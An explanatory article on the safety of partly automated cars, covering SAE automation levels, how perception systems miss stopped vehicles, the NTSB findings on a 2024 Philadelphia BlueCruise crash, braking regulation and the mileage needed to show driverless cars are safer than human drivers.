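# Safety of partly automated cars: perception errors and human takeover

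## What do the levels of driving automation ask of the car and of the person?

Driving automation uses sensors, computers and software to do part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. The systems on the road range from cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead to taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Most systems available to private buyers fall between these two. The car steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches, but a person still has part of the job. That part is hard to see from outside, because two cars can hold the same lane at the same speed while one driver is free to read a newspaper and the other has to watch the road the whole time.

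Engineers, regulators and carmakers classify driving automation on a scale of six levels, numbered 0 to 5, set out in a document called J3016. SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued it in January 2014. SAE took most of the scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, added a level at the top, and has revised the document several times since.

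### Who does what

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving into six tasks: steering; speeding up and slowing down; watching the surroundings, including classifying what is there and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres such as overtaking; and signalling to others with lights or horn. It excludes choosing the destination and route.

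A system's level depends mainly on four functions: steering, speed control, watching for and responding to events, and fallback. Fallback is what happens when something breaks or conditions go beyond those the system can handle. SAE International treats it as separate from driving because a system that can do all of the ordinary driving may still be unable to bring the car to safety in these situations.

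| Level | Steering and speed control | Watching and responding | Fallback | Example, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Person | Person | Person | – |
| 1: driver assistance | Car does one, person the other | Person | Person | – |
| 2: partial automation | Car | Person | Person | Ford BlueCruise |
| 3: conditional automation | Car | Car | Person, when asked | BMW's Level 3 assistant, on the 7 Series before its facelift |
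| 4: high automation | Car | Car | Car | Waymo's ride service, San Francisco Bay Area |
| 5: full automation | Car, everywhere | Car | Car | None |

Although the entry for watching at Level 2 is "person", the system also watches the road to some extent, because it has to find the lane markings and the car in front. It cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to do the rest of the watching and supervise the system throughout. The current edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes Level 2 as support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the standard, puts the test in everyday terms: "if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

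At Level 3 the person no longer has to supervise the driving but must be ready to take over. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it. The person may look away from the road but must stay in the driver's seat, fit to drive and able to notice a takeover request, the car's signal that they must resume driving. After the request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. The person must also react to obvious mechanical trouble, such as a tyre blowing out and dragging the car to one side, even if no alert sounds. They need not notice that a mirror glass has fallen off, because that does not affect how the car drives.

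At Level 4, everyone on board is a passenger and can sleep. This is called driverless operation. The car handles its own fallback, though operators may also provide remote assistance, in which off-site staff send guidance to a stuck car. A Level 5 car would not be restricted to particular roads or conditions. It would have to drive wherever an ordinary driver reasonably could, but it could still stop and wait out a white-out snowstorm.

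The levels in the table differ in availability. Level 2 is easy to buy. Thairath Online's *Update on SAE Levels* (2026) names BlueCruise and Tesla's FSD v14 as systems that steer and change lanes while the driver keeps watching the road. Waymo's cars, the familiar example of Level 4, carry riders in the Bay Area (Walford, 2026, in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicles News*). Level 3 is becoming less available, at least from the German carmakers that did most to promote it. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported in November that BMW does not offer its Level 3 assistant on the facelifted 7 Series. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the trade magazine Autohaus, reports that both BMW and Mercedes-Benz are dropping Level 3 for now.

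### The manufacturer assigns the level

SAE International describes the levels of driving automation as "assigned, rather than measured", and rejects reading them as a ranking of how capable the cars are. A level reflects which jobs the manufacturer intends the person to do, so no complete set of tests could establish it. Poor performance by the car or the person doesn't change the level. A Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep still has the role of taking over on request. A prototype robotaxi that its maker is developing as a Level 4 system is Level 4 even while a safety driver constantly supervises it.

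So a very capable system can be Level 2. Phil Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that an advanced Level 2 system might be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi and remain Level 2 because the manufacturer says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. He also sees an incentive for companies to declare Level 2, because doing so exempts them from the many American state laws on autonomous vehicles that apply only to Levels 3, 4 and 5.

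Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, for example, follows a whole navigation route, including through dense city traffic. In *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, Ashby (2026) reports the company's promise that the system will change lanes, turn at junctions, and stop and start at traffic lights. It is already available in China and should reach Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027. In *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, King (2026) found it impressive for a "Level 2++" system. The plus signs are informal, and J3016 has no fractional or qualified levels because they would blur who is supposed to do what. A driver using a "Level 2++" system has the same duties as one using the most basic lane-centring and cruise control.

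The level also applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can offer several levels. A driver might use Level 1 cruise control on a country road, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature on the motorway and a Level 4 parking feature at the end of the trip, all using much the same hardware. The common phrase "a Level 3 car" can therefore mislead.

### Where a system works and how it stops

A system's level is informative only alongside its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a feature for slow motorway traffic in fair weather, on a well-maintained road with good lane markings and no construction. All of these conditions must hold at once. A higher level is not necessarily harder to engineer, because the difficulty also depends on the domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks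 have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to build.

Level 3 and Level 4 systems have to monitor and enforce the limits of their domain. They should not start outside it, and should begin the fallback when they are about to leave it. However, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines may continue through a short stretch of faded lines by following the car ahead or a digital map, then issue a takeover request if the lines do not reappear soon.

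At Level 2 the driver decides when it is appropriate to use the system. Koopman thinks this is a mistake and wants every Level 2 system to enforce its own limits, because drivers often cannot tell where those limits are. For example, a driver may not know how worn road paint can be before a camera fails to detect it, or how thick haze in a mountain pass must be before it counts as fog. The argument seems right for gradual limits like these. It is weaker when the limit is obvious, as when a system does not detect traffic lights at all and the driver soon learns to handle every one.

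A minimal risk manoeuvre is the automatic slowing, stopping or pulling over that ends the trip when nobody takes control. Depending on what has gone wrong, the car may cross to the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, or it may stop where it is, which still leaves it in some danger if it is in a live motorway lane. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop without human help. A Level 3 system may manage this in some places, such as beside an empty hard shoulder, but not in others, which is why it needs a person ready to take over.

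SAE International calls the stopped state the "minimal risk condition". When a Level 3 car stops in its lane after the driver ignores a takeover request, SAE classes that stop separately, as a "failure mitigation strategy". UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of Level 3 lane-keeping systems, calls the same stop a "minimal risk manoeuvre".

### What the car senses

All of this depends on perception, the sensors and software that detect, classify and track what is around the car. Three kinds of sensor do most of the work at driving speeds:

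- Cameras record the brightness and colour of light. Software can use them to read signs, lane markings and brake lights, but usually has to infer distance from the picture, and darkness, glare and fog all degrade it.
- Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes to measure distance. A shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. Radar copes well with fog and rain but gives only a coarse idea of shape.
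- Lidar times reflected pulses of laser light and builds up a three-dimensional cloud of points. It measures shape and distance finely, though fog and heavy rain scatter its light.

Manufacturers choose different mixtures of sensors. By Ashby's count, the Mercedes system has ten cameras, five radars, twelve ultrasonic sensors and no lidar. Ultrasonic sensors use sound to measure distances of a few metres and mainly help with parking and other tasks at close range.

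Many cars, with or without driving automation, also have two emergency functions. Forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car is closing too fast on something ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision appears imminent. Neither takes over any part of driving for more than a moment, so they fall outside the scale, and a car with only these two functions is at Level 0. They can fail in the same two ways as any other function that relies on perception. A missed object is something real in or near the car's path that perception does not report, or reports too late to act on. A false alarm is a report of a hazard that is not there, and it can make the car brake unnecessarily.

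### Fog and a stopped car

A car may be driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h when it enters fog. The camera images lose contrast, the software detects that the cameras can no longer see far enough, and an alert sounds. The fog is a detected limit, which is a condition that the system detects as beyond its capability, so that it can warn, hand over or stop.

On a clear day, the same car might come up behind a vehicle that has stopped in its lane. If the perception system misses the vehicle, the software that plans the car's path treats the lane as empty, so the car holds its speed and no alert sounds. This is a silent failure, an error that the system does not detect and so gives no warning of.

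An automated car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives the example of a self-driving car that does not recognise a pedestrian in unusual lighting. The sensors work, but the developers did not expect or design for the situation. Carmakers use the ISO 26262 standard for dangers that arise when components break, and ISO 21448 for dangers like this one.

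A breakdown, however, can be a detected limit. In one of SAE International's examples, a radar fails on a Level 3 car, and the system issues a takeover request and slows the car while it waits for the person to take over. Fog can be either a detected limit or a silent failure. If the software does not detect that the fog has thickened, the car keeps driving with impaired perception, and the failure is silent. The kind of problem therefore depends on what the system can detect about its own state, and the hazard alone does not determine it.

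Under Level 2 the driver is meant to notice both the fog and the stopped car, and to step in. The system may warn about the fog, but Koopman stresses that Level 2 automation is not required to warn of a problem. J3016 does not count a temporary lapse caused by a Level 2 system's design limits as a "system failure". At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres every second, so a driver who first sees the stopped vehicle from 150 metres away has roughly four seconds before impact, and has to spend part of that time working out that the car is not going to brake.

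Level 3 requires the driver to deal only with the fog. Contrary to a common misconception, the driver is not also responsible for spotting objects the software has missed. Someone who is allowed to read or watch a film could hardly do this, since they will not be looking when the stopped vehicle comes into view. Emergency braking is not a dependable backup either, because at Level 3 and above it is part of the automated driving system. If perception misses a vehicle, the car may well not brake at all.

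## How does a car fail to detect an object in its path?

An automated car brakes for a stopped vehicle only if several processing steps work. The sensors pick up a signal. Software detects that something is there, classifies it, tracks it over time, combines the results from different sensors, predicts where everything will be in the next few seconds, and computes whether to brake. Some designs merge several of these steps. An error at any step can cause the car to miss an object, and later steps can seldom recover information that an earlier one discarded.

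### From the sensor signal to the brakes

Suppose a dark saloon car has broken down at night in a motorway lane, 150 metres ahead of an automated car with a camera and a forward radar.

The camera needs light from the stopped car. Working tail lamps would provide plenty, but if they aren't working, the camera receives only headlight light reflected by the car's reflectors and dark bodywork. The car also looks small at this distance. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that spans 50 degrees, a car 1.8 metres across covers about 26 pixels. If the signal doesn't stand out from the sensor's noise, the software can't detect the car. Glare and fog can have the same effect.

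Partly automated cars usually detect objects with a neural network trained on a large set of example images. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into low-level perception, which picks out edges, textures and simple shapes, and high-level perception, which assembles them into objects and a description of the scene. The network may miss the stopped car or detect it late. If the stopped car must cover 60 pixels in the image before the network can detect it, it will be only about 66 metres away by then, which leaves less than two seconds at 130 km/h.

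The software also assigns the object a class, such as car, pedestrian or road sign. Later steps depend on this label, because a pedestrian may step sideways, a sign will stay where it is, and a plastic bag does not justify an emergency stop. Rare objects are especially hard to classify, because the training images may include millions of ordinary cars seen from behind but no lorry lying on its side with its roof towards the traffic. The network may then give every class a low score, or give the wrong class a high one. More training data helps, but slowly, since the cars that record it seldom encounter the objects that are still missing.

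Individual detections can appear and disappear from moment to moment, so tracking software links them over time and usually waits for several in a row before it treats an object as real. This filters out many false detections but adds a delay of a fraction of a second. The software can lose track of an object if another vehicle briefly hides it, or if the software keeps changing how it classifies the object, as happened before a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A new track has little history, so the software estimates the object's speed poorly at first.

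Fusion software combines the sensors' data. The radar may detect an echo at 148 metres while the camera software estimates that a car is at 160, and the fusion software has to determine whether these are the same object. If it fails to match them, it has two weak reports instead of one strong one. Designers also have to choose what the system does when only one sensor detects a car. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss 5% of stopped cars, and their misses are independent. A system that brakes only when both detect a car will miss nearly 10%. A system that brakes when either detects one will miss only 0.25%, but it will also brake for either sensor's false alarms. In practice the misses are not fully independent, so adding a second sensor helps less than this.

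Even when the car ahead is stopped, the software has to predict the automated car's own path. On a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,750 metres, the lane shifts sideways by more than 6 metres over 150 metres. If the software underestimates the bend, it can place the stopped car in the wrong lane and treat the path ahead as clear. With pedestrians and cyclists, the more common difficulty is that they change direction.

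In the last step, the car compares the time to collision (the distance divided by the closing speed) with the time it needs to brake. Emergency braking systems tend to brake late, because the driver may be about to steer round the obstacle. They also wait until the detection is reliable enough to act on.

### The confidence threshold

Perception software gives each detection a confidence score, and engineers set the score at which the car will brake. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but makes the car miss more objects. The figures below are invented to illustrate the trade-off, and assume that a fleet of cars meets 100 stopped vehicles in its path and 100,000 harmless things, such as signs and bridges, that give a similar signal.

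| Confidence needed to brake (invented example) | Stopped vehicles missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 100,000 | Share of all braking that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 2 | 3,000 | 97% |
| 3 or more | 6 | 400 | 81% |
| 4 or more | 15 | 40 | 32% |
| 5 | 30 | 3 | 4% |

Harmless objects are so much more common than real hazards that even a small error rate on them can produce more false alarms than correct detections. At a threshold of 3, the software is wrong about only 0.4% of the harmless objects, yet four out of five emergency stops are unnecessary. A needless emergency stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash, so a designer has good reason to choose the bottom row and accept the 30 misses. Only better sensors or software can reduce both false alarms and misses at once.

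A strict confidence threshold also delays braking for objects that the system eventually detects, because confidence usually rises as the car gets closer and the object appears larger in the image.

A false warning does much less harm than false braking, so manufacturers can set warnings to sound on weaker evidence. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes this approach in Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E. The car scores its combined camera and radar detections from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking requires a 5, while forward collision warning has no minimum score.

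### Why radar struggles with stationary vehicles

Radar works in the dark and gets an echo from a stopped car, but it also gets echoes from bridges, signs and crash barriers.

Radar can easily tell a moving vehicle from fixed objects by its speed. If the automated car is travelling at 72 mph and the car in front at 60 mph, the gap between them closes at 12 mph, while the gap to any fixed object straight ahead closes at 72 mph. The gap to a stopped car also closes at 72 mph, so the radar has to distinguish the car from fixed objects by direction, which it measures coarsely. A radar that resolves direction to 3 degrees cannot separate objects less than about 5 metres apart at a range of 100 metres. Five metres is wider than a lane and roughly the height of a motorway bridge above the road, so the echo from a bridge can resemble the echo from a car underneath it.

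Manufacturers have often dealt with this by discounting stationary objects. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle even when the sensors have detected it. The NTSB explains that "stationary" here means a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving, so the exclusion doesn't apply to a car that brakes to a halt within their view. Ford told investigators that it made this choice because signs, overpasses and bridge supports can cause false alarms, and because sudden braking would affect surrounding traffic. It considers its approach consistent with the rest of the industry.

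The 65 mph cut-off seems a reasonable choice for a comfort feature, because a car rarely meets a stopped vehicle on a fast road but often passes under bridges. However, it removes the response to stopped vehicles at the speeds where the driver has the least time to react, and the owner's manual did not mention it.

The limit applies to cruise control, not to automatic emergency braking, which according to the manual can detect stationary and moving vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum. However, Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect the current generation of camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed and at night. So if a Mach-E approached a stopped car at 70 mph in the dark, its cruise control would by design not respond to the car, and Ford did not expect emergency braking to respond either.

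### The Philadelphia crash of 3 March 2024

At 3:16 that morning, a Toyota Prius was standing in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, apparently broken down. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The road was dry and the weather clear, but the spot had little direct street lighting. Roadworks had reduced the speed limit to 45 mph. A Mach-E came up the same lane at about 72 mph (116 km/h) with BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. Neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away before it hit the Elantra. The crash killed the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius, who were both outside their cars or getting out.

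The NTSB attributes the crash mainly to the Ford's driver, who was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. It also recovered a log of what the car's combined camera and radar software reported, five times a second, over the last two seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the log | Distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Moving, 4.65 m to the right | 71 m | 0 |
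| 1.8 | Moving, 5.05 m to the right | 71 m | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | – | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 0.45 m to the left | 15 m | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 0.75 m to the left | 8 m | 0 |
| 0 | Stationary, 0.95 m to the left | 0 m | 0 |

The moving vehicle in the first two rows was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the Elantra was then about 64 metres from the Ford. The software was therefore reporting a car in the next lane, slightly beyond the Elantra, rather than the Elantra.

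This was also about the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. A car travelling at 71 mph needs about 58 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 g after a 0.2-second delay, as the NTSB assumes in its calculations. The Ford covered most of the remaining distance over the next 1.4 seconds, during which the Elantra did not appear in the log.

The camera captured the Elantra. The car saved a small still picture every second, and the one from a second before impact shows a vehicle about 30 metres away in the left lane, with what looks like a person beside it. The log for the same moment has no vehicle, so the failure at that moment came in the processing after the image was captured. It is harder to say exactly where, because the module stored data only on the vehicle it had selected as the one ahead, although the car tracks other objects too. The radar may already have been receiving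 echoes from the Elantra that the software rejected or had not yet linked to a vehicle.

According to the NTSB, the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar, because the camera software never reported a threat. Since false alarms are a greater concern for emergency braking than for a warning, the system may have required more than a radar signal to brake. This explanation fits the record, but the NTSB offers it tentatively.

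A lower threshold would have made little difference 0.4 seconds before impact, because even immediate full braking would have taken less than 10 mph off the impact speed. The main failure was that the Elantra appeared in the log so late. Treating radar signals less strictly could have helped earlier if there were usable echoes, but the log does not show whether there were. The car requested a collision warning in the final 0.2 seconds. Investigators could not establish whether it sounded, but it would have come too late anyway.

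The NTSB had only two seconds of data and could not tell whether the Genesis had hidden the Elantra from the Ford until shortly before the crash. But a similar crash in San Antonio, Texas, eight days earlier suggests that a blocked view is not the whole explanation. Another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph, also at night. The road gave a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that no vehicle ahead had suddenly revealed it. Emergency braking did not engage in that crash either. That Mach-E kept less data, so there is no comparable record of what it detected.

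### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

The Philadelphia car's failure was silent, in the sense used earlier, and nothing in the car appears to have been broken. The NTSB found no mechanical defects that predated the crash, emergency braking was switched on, and the camera's blockage checks gave normal values.

Hazards of this kind fall under ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Van der Ploeg and colleagues define two of its terms. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in what the designers specified or in how well the system performs. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that turns the shortcoming into dangerous behaviour. In Philadelphia, the insufficiency was weak detection of stationary vehicles, and the triggering conditions probably included darkness and high speed. Under the standard, developers should look for such combinations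 before a car goes on sale and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

An analysis under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, can miss the same hazard. The standard rates each hazard by severity, by how often the situation arises, and by how easily the driver could control it. Hazards with a low enough combination of these ratings are classed as QM (quality management), which carries no special safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm applied both standards to a hazard in which a hands-off Level 2 feature switches on when the road is unsuitable, because the perception system has wrongly judged that the conditions are met. In the fault analysis, they rated this QM because a Level 2 driver remains responsible for the car. In the SOTIF analysis, they gave it the same ratings for severity (severe injuries, survival probable) and controllability, but treated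 it as a hazard that needed further assessment. They traced a possible cause to a hidden flaw in what the network had learned.

The case is a worked example and includes no road tests. It still shows a weakness in the QM rating, which depends on the driver to catch the error. If drivers are not watching, as in both Ford crashes, the hazard is harder to control than the analysis assumes.

Under ISO 21448, developers set their own acceptance criteria, and the standard does not specify a speed from which a car must be able to stop. One option is to require that the automated function carry no more risk than a competent human driver. Developers then turn this criterion into measurable targets for simulation, test tracks and public roads. How demanding the process is depends a good deal on their targets and on whether they think of the right triggering conditions.

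### Test speeds and the US braking standard

The Mach-E had done well in the main safety tests, but none of them covered a stationary car at motorway speed. According to the NTSB, these were the highest speeds in the stopped-vehicle tests when Ford built the cars:

- 25 mph for emergency braking and 45 mph for collision warning in the US government's New Car Assessment Program.
- 25 mph for emergency braking at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund.
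- 80 km/h, or about 50 mph, at Euro NCAP, the European testing programme.

The NTSB therefore considered the systems' failure at 72 and 75 mph "not unexpected", though it did not test what current systems can do at those speeds. It also concluded that if the Philadelphia car had been traveling at the 45 mph limit, it would have been more likely to warn its driver sooner or to reduce the severity of the crash. The tests have since become harder. IIHS raised its top test speed to 43 mph in 2025, and Euro NCAP has added scenarios, run at up to 56 mph, in which the car in front moves aside to reveal a moving vehicle.

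A US rule would go much further. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. It requires automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning on all new cars and light trucks, and sets minimum performance for both. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph, and pedestrians at up to about 45 mph. The requirements also apply in darkness with dipped headlights.

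Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard sets no minimum for how much they must slow the car. At the speed of the Philadelphia crash, a car could therefore brake just before impact and still comply, whereas at the 45 mph limit it would have had to avoid the Elantra entirely. Even partial braking can make a large difference if it starts early enough. In an NTSB example, a car traveling at 74 mph starts to brake at the distance it would need to stop from 62 mph, and hits a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. In the crash data the NTSB cites, the lower impact speed reduces the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

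As it stands, the rule applies to most manufacturers from 1 September 2029, but that date is uncertain. A revision in November 2024 clarified the warning signals and corrected one of the pedestrian tests, but made none of the other changes that petitioners wanted (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The carmakers' trade association went to court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reported in April that the case was on hold while the government reviewed the rule.

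On 24 November 2026 the government proposed to move the deadline to 1 September 2031. The change is still a proposed rule open for public comment, despite the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the change. NHTSA says the technology has progressed less than it expected. In its preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, which were also the conditions in both Ford crashes. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking.

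Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it would put road users at further risk (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). Under a voluntary commitment, 20 manufacturers now fit emergency braking to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the US, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The delay would give manufacturers two more years before they must make it work at 62 mph and in the dark.

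### What end-to-end learning changes

The Mach-E's software has separate stages that pass explicit objects and scores between them. Some newer systems, of which Tesla's FSD is the best known, use end-to-end learned driving instead. Developers train one neural network, or several networks together, to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking. Much of the training data is recorded human driving.

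This can remove some of the causes of missed objects. Engineers don't have to write a rule that discounts stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. A faint shape in the road and a sudden swerve by the car in front can together affect the planned path, even if neither would pass a threshold alone.

Developers still have to trade misses against false alarms, but they do so during training. Human drivers very rarely make an emergency stop on an open motorway, so recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples of when to make one. Developers can add simulated cases or give the rare ones more weight, but both also affect how often the car brakes unnecessarily. Objects absent from the training data are still a problem, and the network may not give them a low score that would mark them as unfamiliar.

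Errors are also harder to trace in end-to-end systems. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that AI algorithms in general are opaque and can behave unpredictably. The system in the Philadelphia crash had an entry for the vehicle ahead, so investigators could establish that the Elantra was missing from the log until 0.4 seconds before impact. A purely end-to-end system does not have to contain such an entry. Developers can also train the network to output a list of objects, but the car's planned path does not necessarily depend on that list, so the car could list a stopped vehicle and still fail to brake.

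## Why can rare perception errors keep a human responsible?

Every perception system eventually misses something, however its software is organised. Whether a car can operate without a driver depends on how often it misses things and how often those misses cause a crash. The usual standard is the human driver, which is demanding because people crash rarely per mile driven.

### How often human drivers crash

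About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one per 91 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a lower rate for the first quarter of 2026, at 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles.

Less serious crashes are far more common. According to national figures cited by Waymo, 10.5 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. That is 3.3 vehicles per million miles, or about one crash per vehicle every 300,000 miles. The true rate is higher because an estimated 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

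These figures count vehicles, so a collision between two cars counts twice. Counting each collision once gives 1.9 per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with that lower number would be unfair to the fleet, because the fleet's rate includes every collision with an outside vehicle but only the fleet's own miles.

### From a miss rate to dangerous events

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car detects 99.99% of the objects it has to respond to, such as a braking car or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and meets one such object per mile. On average, it would miss one object every 10,000 miles, which is roughly a year's driving for a private owner.

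Most misses do no harm, because the pedestrian waits or the slow car turns off. But an average vehicle covers 300,000 miles between police-reported crashes, and this car would miss 30 objects over that distance. If more than one of those misses led to such a crash, missed objects alone would give the car a higher crash rate than human drivers.

| Objects detected (invented example) | Miles between misses, at 1 object per mile | Miles between misses, at 10 objects per mile | Misses per 91 million miles, at 1 object per mile |
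|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 910,000 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,100 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 91 |

An attentive driver greatly reduces the number of unhandled misses. At one object per mile, the car in the middle row has one unhandled miss every million miles if the driver catches 99 of every 100 misses, but one every 20,000 miles if the driver catches only half. So a manufacturer can sell a Level 2 car whose perception would be much too unreliable for driverless use, provided that people actually supervise it. Because the misses are silent, the car cannot warn the driver when one occurs, so the driver has to watch all 10,000 miles to catch a single miss.

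### Single frames and whole encounters

Developers often measure detection accuracy on single images, but a car does not have to detect an object in every image. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 120 frames of an object in view for four seconds, and tracking software can bridge a few gaps. If errors in different frames were independent, even a mediocre detector would be good enough. A detector that missed the object in 10% of frames would have a one-in-a-million chance of missing it in any given six frames in a row.

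In the Philadelphia crash, the log showed no vehicle ahead in six consecutive entries. Errors tend to persist in this way because their causes, such as a car being dark and oddly placed, are still present in the next frame.

A low average miss rate across frames can hide objects that the software nearly always misses. Suppose 999 objects in 1,000 are ordinary, and the software misses them in 1% of frames. The remaining object is unusual, such as a lorry on its side, and the software misses it in 99% of frames. The average miss rate is then about 1.1%, barely higher than for ordinary objects alone. Yet the car will go a full second without detecting the unusual object in about three of every four encounters with it, even if errors in individual frames are independent. This happens in about 7 of every 10,000 encounters with objects of any kind. Safety depends on the share of encounters in which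 the car fails to detect the object in time to act, and frame accuracy alone is a poor guide to that share.

### The rule of three

Showing that dangerous events are rare enough takes a lot of driving. Suppose a car drives *n* miles without an event, and the true rate is *r* events per mile. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of getting through all of them without an event is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

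(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When r is very small, ln(1 − r) ≈ −r, so n × r ≈ 3 and the upper bound on r is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A car that has driven a million miles without a crash could still plausibly have a true crash rate of three per million miles, close to the human average, although the rate may be much lower.

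*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the exact form of this equation to calculate how many miles would show that autonomous cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US rate it uses, for 2013, is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 2025 death rate gives 273 million miles.

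The calculation rests on several assumptions, some of them generous to the car:

- Nobody dies during the test, which is why 275 million is a minimum.
- The human death rate is a known, fixed number. In fact it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.
- The benchmark covers all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall figure. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and raise the mileage.
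- The car and its driving conditions do not change. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, makes this condition explicit.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because developers update their software and move into new cities. Strictly speaking, the count of miles should restart after each change. In practice, companies add up miles across software versions, which is reasonable if updates seldom make the car worse.

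Once some deaths occur, the mileage rises steeply. To estimate a rate to within 20%, a fleet has to accumulate about 96 events, whatever their severity. Kalra and Paddock give these figures:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
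| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. Their fleet of 100 cars now looks small, and the mileage in the first row of the table is within reach. The 11 billion miles in the last row are still out of reach, since they would take 21 years even at 10 million miles a week. However, a bigger safety improvement takes fewer miles to prove, so testing can show that a car is safer than human drivers much sooner if it is several times safer than if it is only slightly safer.

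### Less severe crashes, simulation and safety cases

Injuries and minor crashes accumulate much faster than deaths, so they give earlier evidence. But they are a guide to deaths only if the ratio of severe to minor crashes is similar for automated and human-driven cars, which is doubtful. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported ones. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were also much less common. A fleet with such a different mix of crashes may have a different number of deaths per injury, so multiplying its injury count by the human ratio could overestimate or underestimate its deaths.

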